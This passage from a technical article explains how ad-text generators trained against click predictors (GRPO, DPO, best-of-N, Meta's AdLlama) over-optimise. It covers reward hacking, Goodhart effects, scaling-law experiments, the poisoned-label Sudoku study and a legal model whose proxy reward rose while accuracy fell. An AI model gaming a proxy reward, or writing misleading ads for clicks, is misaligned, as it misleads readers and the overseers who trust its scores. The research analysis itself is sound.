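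*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO doesn't lead to the exponential formula. GRPO rescales the rewards and uses a penalty whose gradient differs from that of the KL divergence above, and each of these changes the optimum. The factor of 148 therefore applies only to the standard objective, but GRPO also shifts probability towards texts that the predictor overrates. In a group of two, the higher-scoring text gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the gap, so an error of 0.001 that puts the wrong text first does as much damage as an error of 0.5. Vojnovic and Yun add that at common settings such as $\beta=0.04$ the reward may largely outweigh the reference model.

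GRPO is now used in advertising. Wang and colleagues at Baidu use it with their CTCVR reward, and *CutAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses it to plan video ads. Part of that system's reward comes from a frozen classifier of click-rate levels, whose inputs include keywords and product attributes. CutAgent sets $\beta$ to 0.04, the value DeepSeek used for mathematics. GRPO's normalisation removes the scale of the reward, which makes it more reasonable to reuse the value for a different kind of reward.

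Removing the penalty ($\beta=0$) would be riskier, because the optimal generator would then write only the highest-scoring text for each product, even if that text scores highest only because of a predictor error. The textbook reports that many developers now remove the penalty when they train models to reason, but there the reward often comes from checking whether an answer is correct, and no such check exists for a predicted click.

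### Best-of-N

Best-of-N leaves the generator's weights alone and only selects among $N$ texts from the reference model. Readers still see a different mix of texts than the reference model writes, and researchers commonly gave the KL divergence between the two as

$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is about 1.84 nats for $N=16$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not an equality. It is nearly exact if each individual text is so improbable that the samples rarely contain duplicates. It can also be far off. If a generator has only two possible outputs and they are equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

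Best-of-$N$ selection depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose again that 1% of the shoe shop's ads falsely promise free delivery and that these always score highest. Best-of-16 picks one whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens $1-0.99^{16}$, or 15%, of the time. The result is the same whether the predictor overrates the promise by 0.5 or by 5. Best-of-$N$ can make a text at most $N$ times as probable as it was, whereas the KL-penalised optimum has no such limit. A large $N$ is still very harmful, since best-of-100 would pick the false promise 63% of the time.

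Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen text can also score higher on the predictor than a fresh sample from the reference model up to $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 94% for $N=16$. This follows from selecting the text with the highest score, and it would hold even if the scores had nothing to do with clicks.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate predictor. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the generator:

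$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x).$$

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model of which text wins a comparison. Both texts in a pair have the same context, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves a loss that needs only the generator, the reference model and the pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

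The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, compared with the reference model. A pair has more influence if the generator currently ranks the loser above the winner.

Predictor error remains even without a separate predictor, because the generator's own probabilities now serve as the predictor and come from the same pairs, with the same noise and confounders. Loghmani's model picked up "Happy Monday" this way. DPO differs in that it usually trains on a fixed set of texts. It doesn't keep sampling new ones in search of a higher score, but it also gets no feedback on the new texts that the generator starts to write.

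*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* uses DPO because Alibaba's click data was too delayed and noisy to train a good predictor. The first model learned from 50,000 pairs, each made of a generated product title and the human-written title it had beaten in a live test. In a new live test, the model's titles got a higher CTR than the human-written ones for only 42.1% of products.

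The researchers attributed the failure to training pairs with too few page views. Models trained on pairs with at most 100 views ordered well-measured pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for models trained on pairs with more than 500 views. The researchers then generated more varied titles by imitating successful ones, and collected 500,000 pairs. With the new data, plain DPO won for 56.0% of products and raised CTR by 3.48%. Much of the original failure therefore came from the data rather than the method.

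They then gave more weight to pairs with a large CTR gain and halved the weight of any pair whose order did not repeat in a second, identical test. This raised the win rate to 60.2% and the CTR gain to 4.76%. In full deployment, the generated titles raised CTR by only 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%.

*AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a video-ad system at TikTok, compares DPO with GRPO. On predicted performance, drafts from the DPO model had a win rate of 54.2%, and drafts from a GRPO model trained on that prediction had a win rate of 61.0%. A reward model judged the drafts, so the result shows that GRPO is better at raising the predicted score, but not necessarily at winning viewers. On a second reward model, based on a rubric of human standards, the same GRPO drafts won only 51.7% of the time. Adding the rubric to the training reward raised this to 55.9% and lowered the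 win rate on predicted performance by only half a point.

### AdLlama

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* is the fullest public account of training against a click predictor and then testing the result on real users. It covers Text Generation, a feature of Meta's ad-buying tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Up to five versions can run, and Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that perform best.

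When the feature launched in November 2023, the suggestions came from a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which the company had trained to imitate rewrites by a larger model. A second version also learned from rewrites by human contractors. Meta created AdLlama by training that second version further on predicted clicks.

The predictor's training data came from an older feature that let advertisers test several of their own texts. Meta's researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions on Facebook, and paired texts from ads that were otherwise identical. They trained the predictor on the resulting set of about 7 million pairs of human-written texts, and it reached about 57% accuracy on held-out pairs.

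The researchers then trained the generator with PPO, using about 5.5 million human-written ad texts as input. Their objective has an extra term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\alpha\,\text{length}(y)\big].$$

Training included a length penalty because the generator tended to write texts that were too long. Facebook users may click more on longer ads, or the predictor may overrate length. The penalty discourages long texts in either case, so its use doesn't show which explanation is correct.

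PPO reliably raised the predicted score, but after enough training steps the texts began to turn irrelevant or repetitive, even with both the KL and length penalties. The researchers attributed this to over-optimisation and dealt with it by selecting a checkpoint, a copy of the generator saved partway through training. To make the selection, they monitored the run with a second predictor trained on a different part of the data and asked people to compare a small number of texts.

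A second predictor can reveal errors that the first one learned by chance from its own sample, but it is much less useful for finding errors in the data as a whole. Divergent delivery, for instance, would bias both predictors in the same way. The human judges might notice repetitive or off-topic text, but they could hardly detect that bias.

The live test ran for 10 weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the rest the imitation model it was built on. After adjusting for differences such as the advertisers' earlier click rates, CTR was 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group ($p=0.0296$), equivalent to a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%.

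The estimated increase of 6.7% is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from 0.6% to 13%. Without adjustment, the CTR was 3.44% for AdLlama and 3.04% for the comparison group, a relative difference of 13% ($p=0.0046$). Both analyses favour AdLlama, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the training increased real clicks.

Some of the gain may come from more ad variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created the same number of ads but 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average instead of 16.8), which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from. That could raise CTR even if the average text were no better. The test also compared AdLlama with the imitation model, so it does not show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

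Advertisers chose which of AdLlama's texts to run. They could reject a suggestion that promised free delivery if their shop charged for it, and they would probably have rejected repetitive texts too. The 6.7% result therefore applies to AdLlama together with an advertiser who selects and edits its output. It is weak evidence about how a system would perform if it ran its texts without review, as OpenAI's default setting allows.

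The test measured clicks, impressions, and the numbers of ads and variations. Conversions were too noisy to use, so it is unknown whether the extra clicks led to extra sales. The test also did not measure the ads' accuracy, so the 6.7% would include any extra clicks from readers who were misled.

### How a weak predictor can bring a real gain

A predictor that picks the better of two texts only 57% of the time can still be useful for training if the procedure uses this small advantage often enough. If two texts have CTRs of 3.0% and 3.2%, choosing at random gives an average of 3.10%, and choosing the better one 57% of the time gives 3.114%. Selecting from more candidates increases the gain. If scores and actual CTRs both follow a bell curve, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between them. The best-scoring of 16 texts has a score that averages 1.77 standard deviations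 above the mean, so its actual CTR averages about 0.39 standard deviations above the mean. If the texts' CTRs average 3.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the chosen text averages about 3.12%, a relative gain of 4%.

That calculation is only a rough guide to AdLlama. Because the observed click rates are noisy, the predictor's true accuracy on human-written ads was probably above 57%. Its accuracy on ads written by AdLlama is unknown.

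Training can also exploit a weak signal better than selection can, because the generator learns habits that apply to all its ads. If ads that mention a specific benefit get slightly more clicks, the predictor may misjudge many individual ads and still score such ads higher on average. Over millions of samples, the unrelated errors largely cancel, and the generator learns to mention benefits. But if the predictor consistently overrates ads containing a particular phrase, the generator learns to use that phrase just as readily, because repeated sampling does not cancel a consistent error.

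For the KL-penalised optimum, the condition for a real gain is exact. Lowering $\beta$ is the same as raising $1/\beta$, and as it rises the average actual CTR changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\text{ctr}]=\text{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r,\text{ctr}).$$

The covariance is positive if texts with higher scores tend to have higher actual click rates. This can be true even if the predictor ranks nearly half of all pairs of texts in the wrong order. However, the covariance is computed over the texts that the generator writes at the current $\beta$, and these change as $\beta$ falls. A predictor's scores can have a positive covariance with click rates on the reference model's ads, but a zero or negative covariance on the ads of a generator that has moved far from that model.

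Accuracy also doesn't determine how fast the generator improves. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow if the predictor gives nearly the same score to all the texts the generator is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on the training time grows tenfold when the variance of the scores falls a thousandfold. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model that spread its scores more widely could raise the true reward faster than a more accurate one. In some cases it worked better than training on the true reward. Razin and colleagues warn that lower accuracy also makes reward hacking more likely, so a fast early gain doesn't justify continuing to train.

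A gain is not guaranteed, either. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a live test of a recommendation system trained with GRPO. Some offline reward metrics had improved, but the changes in the main measures of user engagement were small and not statistically significant.

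## Why optimisation inflates predicted scores, and what scaling experiments found

Even a predictor whose errors average zero will overrate the texts it ranks highest. A text can rank first because readers like it or because the predictor overestimates it, and when there are many candidates, the top text has usually benefited from both. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

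Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) raises the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are 1 apart.

### The best of sixteen ads

Suppose the generator writes 16 ads for the shoe shop. Their true CTRs vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Both are normally distributed, and the errors are unrelated to the true CTRs. The predicted CTRs then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.4^2}$, or 0.447 points. The highest of 16 predictions averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted gain from choosing that ad is $1.77\times0.447$, or 0.79 points.

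Only part of that gain is real. Write $V$ for an ad's true advantage over the average and $X$ for the predictor's error. For an ad with a predicted gain of $g$, the true gain averages

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X=g]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,g=\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.16}\,g=0.2\,g.$$

The winner's true gain is therefore about 0.16 points, so its actual CTR is 2.16%, compared with a predicted 2.79%. Selection still helps, because picking an ad at random would gain nothing, but selecting with a perfect predictor would gain 0.35 points.

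Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average according to how unreliable it is. The shoe shop would divide every predicted difference by five, which makes the forecast for the winner correct. The shop still runs the same ad, because the ranking stays the same. The ranking could change only if the predictor were less reliable for some ads than for others. In training with a KL penalty, dividing the scores by five has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by five, so the generator stays closer to the reference model.

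Live tests suffer from the same effect. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) warn that A/B tests often overstate the benefit of the changes companies select for launch. If the shoe shop gave each of its 16 ads 2,000 real impressions and kept the one with the most clicks, the winner's observed gain would average about 0.66 points and its true gain about 0.19, barely better than using the predictor. The shop can reduce this error by running a longer test, whereas rerunning the predictor on the same ads would repeat its errors. With 20,000 impressions per ad, the true gain would be about 0.32 points.

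### When errors have heavy tails

The shape of the error distribution hardly affects the result for 16 ads, but it does affect the result for 10,000. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function as $x$ grows. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Both have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and gains are in percentage points of CTR.

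| Ads to choose from | Predicted gain, normal errors | True gain, normal errors | Predicted gain, heavy tails | True gain, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 1.51 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.29 | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 7.0 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, the true gain keeps rising slowly. A very high score usually combines a good ad with a favourable error, because neither is likely to be large enough alone. With heavy-tailed errors, the true gain peaks at around 20 ads and then falls towards zero, while the predicted gain keeps growing. This is because a very high score usually comes from a single extreme error, which is as likely on a poor ad as on a good one. The two predictors have the same mean squared error, so this standard validation measure would not distinguish them.

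Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They assumed that only texts scoring above a threshold are kept and that errors are independent of true quality. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality, the average true quality of the kept texts returns to that of unselected texts as the threshold rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and true quality has no upper limit, that average rises without limit.

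They also proved that a KL penalty may fail to prevent the problem. If the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, a generator can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs a generator that matches the reference model on almost all of its output but produces extremely high-scoring texts slightly more often. Suppose a generator raises the share of its ads that score above $t$ to $1/t$ and leaves the relative frequencies of its other ads unchanged. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for a heavy-tailed reference model, where the original share above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and for a light-tailed one, where it is $e^{-t}$.

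| Threshold $t$ | New share of ads above $t$ | KL in nats, heavy tail | KL in nats, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

The average score rises by about 1 or more in every row. In the last row, 999 of every 1,000 ads come from the same mix as before, so the overall click rate can hardly have improved. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for the heavy-tailed change is 0.0013, negligible next to the gain in score. For the light tail, the KL divergence levels off at about 1 nat instead of falling towards zero.

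The proof shows that such generators exist and score well, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the divergence grow together. They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using 30,000 random token sequences on each and 16,000 texts from a chat model on the larger one. The distributions looked approximately normal in two of the three tests, and the third was ambiguous.

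A direct search for high-scoring strings found nothing dangerous either. The best string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially.

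A bounded reward rules out the extreme version of the problem, but the bound on predicted click rates is too high to help much. A predicted click rate can't exceed 100%, whereas the score of a pairwise predictor usually has no upper limit. For the shoe shop, 100% is more than 200 standard deviations above the average prediction, and the true gain in the earlier table had almost vanished by the time the winner's predicted click rate reached 9%.

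### Which predictors are safe to optimise

A predictor would be safe however hard the company trains against it if no change to the generator could raise the average predicted score while lowering the average true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call such a predictor unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They proved that if the generator can mix its outputs in any proportions, the only unhackable predictors are those that give every generator the same average score, which makes them useless, and those that rank all possible generators exactly as the true reward does.

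Training against a predictor can lower the true CTR even if the predictor ranks every text correctly. Suppose three shoe ads have true CTRs of 2.0%, 2.4% and 3.0%, and the predictor ranks them correctly but scores them 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.0%. A generator that writes the first and third ads equally often has a predicted and a true CTR of 2.5%. If training makes it always write the second ad, the predicted CTR rises to 2.8% and the true CTR falls to 2.4%. Best-of-N would be safe with this predictor because it uses only the order of the scores.

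The result changes if the company chooses from a finite list of generators, such as a few saved checkpoints. Useful unhackable predictors then always exist, including some that ignore part of what matters. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. Rewarding only the attic makes the reward hackable, because cleaning the attic would then score higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

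Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Training on a hackable predictor can go wrong, but it doesn't always. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, under which a case is reward hacking only if the optimised generator has a lower true reward than the original generator. By that standard, choosing the best of 16 shoe ads isn't reward hacking, even though the predicted gain is five times the true gain.

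### The gold-model experiments

Measuring how far training can go before the true reward falls requires the true reward of a great many generated texts, and human judgements of them all would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model as the true reward. This model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences to follow instructions.

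The gold model scored pairs of answers from the generator and always marked the higher-scoring one as the winner. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxies, which are smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the generator's output against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy corresponds to the click predictor, and the gold model to the readers.

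The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats and corresponds to picking the best of about 150 texts. The gain is back to zero at $d=4$, or 16 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope would be infinite there.

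Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. It still fitted when they tested it on up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit to data they had already seen.

PPO moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and for the same decline. A KL limit in nats that suits best-of-N could therefore stop PPO too early. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

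Larger proxies gave better results. For PPO, $\alpha$ stayed about the same across proxy sizes and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, so the decline came later. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted little better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

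A larger generator was not more prone to over-optimisation. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the generator reached at a given distance, but didn't improve the gold score at that distance. In effect, it only made the generator stop earlier, as ending the training sooner would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds for advertising, a company can use the penalty to control how far the generator moves, but not to get better ads at a given distance.

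### Why the gold score falls

Normal, independent errors would produce the steady rise in the shoe shop's table, not the decline. For such errors, Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for the true share of a predicted gain. They attribute the decline mainly to texts unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. AdLlama's overlong ads may be a case of this.

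Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they too needed another explanation for Gao's results. They suggest that the errors depend on true quality. In their example, a predictor is exact on very good and very bad texts but makes large errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling texts, even though the errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality. Something similar could happen with ads if, say, the predictor had seen many excellent and terrible ads from large brands but few ordinary ads from small shops.

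If unfamiliar text is the problem, retraining the predictor on new texts should help. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add $\beta d\ln k$ to the final gold score, or about $1.4\beta d$ for four rounds. They assumed, without testing, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant from round to round and that the distances add up.

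The true reward often rises and then falls as optimisation increases, but not always. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four possible courses for the true reward under best-of-N and related methods: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

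*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a large error is harmless if it is the same for every text, but a much smaller one can do damage if it favours the kinds of text that training makes more common.

### Over-optimisation without a separate predictor

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the problem also occurs with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of texts, and with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, generators with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven strengths of KL penalty. The paper scored each generator by how often GPT-4 preferred its summary to the one in the dataset.

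With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and the generators moved further from the reference model. Generators with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest generator deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest was the most robust, especially with IPO.

Gao's reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

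Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship, among generators of the same size, between how many pairs a generator ordered correctly as an implicit predictor and how often its summaries won. An advertiser using DPO therefore couldn't safely choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on held-out pairs.

This happens because the DPO loss does not determine how probable untested ads should be. Suppose the shoe shop has compared two ads in two small tests, and each ad won once. A third ad has never been tested, so the data contain no evidence against it. The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two tested ads, and it is lowest when they stay equally probable relative to the reference model. A generator can achieve this by giving each of them a 50% chance, or by giving each a tiny, equal chance and writing the third ad nearly all the time.

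Rafailov and colleagues showed that training can produce this outcome. They trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, and all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data. Contradictory results like the shoe shop's are common with click data. Alibaba's researchers gave such pairs less weight, which reduces their influence but provides the generator with no information about untested texts.

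### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons that the predictor learned from and $K$ the KL budget, the largest divergence the company allows. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$. In more detail, their theory limits the gain to about

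$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all texts that are relevant to a given prompt.

The proof combines two limits. The first comes from the KL budget. If the true rewards of texts follow a normal distribution, raising the average true reward by $g$ standard deviations requires at least $g^2/2$ nats of KL divergence. With $K$ nats, the gain is therefore at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, even for someone who knows the true reward of every text.

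The second limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ texts, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. In the model, the data give no information about any other text, so its expected reward is the average. No method can do better than picking the best of the $2pM$ relevant texts. The highest of $n$ normal draws averages no more than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, which explains the logarithm in the limit.

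Aouad and colleagues also showed that a suitable dataset can come close to these limits. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ texts and compare every pair once, which gives a complete ranking. The generator draws a random group of about $e^K$ relevant texts and picks the highest-ranked. If the labels are noisy, the share of comparisons a text wins replaces its exact rank, and the loss from the noise disappears as the data grow. The gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit when both budgets are large.

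According to this theory, the KL budget should grow in line with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the data. With a larger one, the generator may exploit the predictor's errors, because the data can't support any further gain.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, much larger than Gao's, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed generator produced 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For 128 new prompts, the researchers used each proxy to choose from varying numbers of answers, up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score across those numbers.

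For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for one in $M$. The pattern was similar for the larger proxies and for exponential weighting, which approximates the KL-penalised optimum. It held when noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was somewhat looser. The gold scores for individual prompts were visibly skewed, so the pattern doesn't seem to require exactly normal rewards.

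The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\ln M$ and $\sqrt{\ln M}$ have almost the same shape. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, practically the same as the square root, and it fit slightly better with noisy labels. The square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The curves were fitted to the size of the peak gain, so they do not directly test the advice to set $K$ near $\ln(pM)$.

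Meta's data can illustrate what the law would imply. The predictor in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* learned from about 7 million pairs, and the natural logarithm of 7 million is 15.8. The table shows the resulting budget under two assumptions about relevance. Under the second, only one text in 10,000 is relevant to a given ad, because a comparison between two dentists' ads is little help in judging shoe ads. The last column uses the shoe shop's standard deviation of 0.2 points.

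| Share of texts relevant to an ad | Pairs | KL budget in nats | Limit on the gain, in standard deviations | Limit on the gain, in points of CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 million | 15.8 | 5.6 | 1.12 |
| All | 14 million | 16.5 | 5.7 | 1.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 million | 6.6 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 million | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.76 |

Doubling the data raises the limit by only 2% to 5%. The choice of $p$ matters far more, and nobody has measured it for ads. The calculation also assumes that true click rates are independent and normally distributed, that Meta's pairs were chosen without regard to their results, and that the labels are wrong only by chance.

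AdLlama's measured gain was about 0.2 points, well below all of these limits, so they should not be read as forecasts. The 15.8 nats figure is not a safe distance for training either. The theory assumes that comparisons carry no information about texts outside the dataset, but AdLlama writes new ads, and its predictor has to score them by their resemblance to old ones. Scoring by resemblance can produce gains that the theory leaves out, but it can also produce the kind of errors on unfamiliar text that probably caused the decline in Gao's experiments.

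### From gold models to real clicks

The diminishing returns and the growing gap between predicted and true gains probably carry over to click predictors. Both follow from selecting on imperfect scores, whatever the scores measure. The fitted constants and the safe distances in nats probably don't carry over, because the proxies in those experiments had several advantages that a click predictor lacks.

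The proxies used by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues were trained on answers from the same generator whose answers they later scored, which is one advantage they had over Meta's predictor. Meta's predictor was trained on ads written by people and then scored ads written by a model, so the text it scored was unfamiliar from the start of the generator's training. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed generator, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

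The gold model may make the proxies' task too easy. Both are language models that output a score, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could limit what their results show about real settings. It may be easier for a small model to imitate a large one than to predict what readers will do. The experiments also define the gold score as the truth, so they can reveal predictor error but not metric mismatch.

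The noisy runs had about as much random noise as some ad comparisons. They had 33.6% of their labels reversed, and in the earlier example of two ads with CTRs of 3.0% and 3.2%, the worse ad won about 36% of the time. The $\ln M$ pattern still held in those runs, though many ad pairs will be closer and noisier than the pair in the example.

Confounding is more serious than random error because more data doesn't remove it. Suppose Facebook's delivery system consistently shows certain wordings to frequent clickers, and the resulting bias in predicted CTR has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the same as the true differences between ads. Even with unlimited data of the same kind, which would eliminate the random errors, only half of any predicted gain would be real. Picking the best of 16 ads would then gain 0.25 points, compared with 0.35 for a perfect predictor. If training also made the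 favoured wordings more extreme than any in the log, the real share could fall below half.

The decline can begin early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward, in a task where the researchers could check the answers without a gold model. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model cited more sources, used more legal jargon and wrote 86 more words per answer. On a set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

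The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. If that figure is an average per token, as is common in GRPO training, the divergence for a whole answer was far larger, and the logged figure can't be compared directly with Gao's distances. Either way, a company that judged this run by its reward and KL divergence would have seen the score rise while the generator appeared to have barely changed.

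## How generated text has exploited click and reaction predictors

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) give three reasons why a predictor gives high scores to bad texts: its training data may contain wrong labels, the data may contain correlations that are real but unrelated to quality, or the generator may write texts unlike anything in the data. They demonstrated each cause with small translation and summarisation models and with Sudoku puzzles written out as text.

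In those experiments, the true reward was the quality of the output, so a high score for a bad text was always a predictor error. When the target is clicks or other reactions, a generator can also get more of them without writing anything more useful, which is metric mismatch. Distinguishing the two failures requires live results, which several of the published cases lack.

### Patterns learned from wrong labels

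Sudoku suits this kind of experiment because a program can check every answer. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a completed 9×9 grid and has to write the rest without repeating a number in any row, column or 3×3 box. Pang and colleagues trained a predictor on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. They deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the data) as valid and made these the only grids that ended in 7.

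The predictor correctly classified 99.3% of held-out grids. It also accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers showed it.

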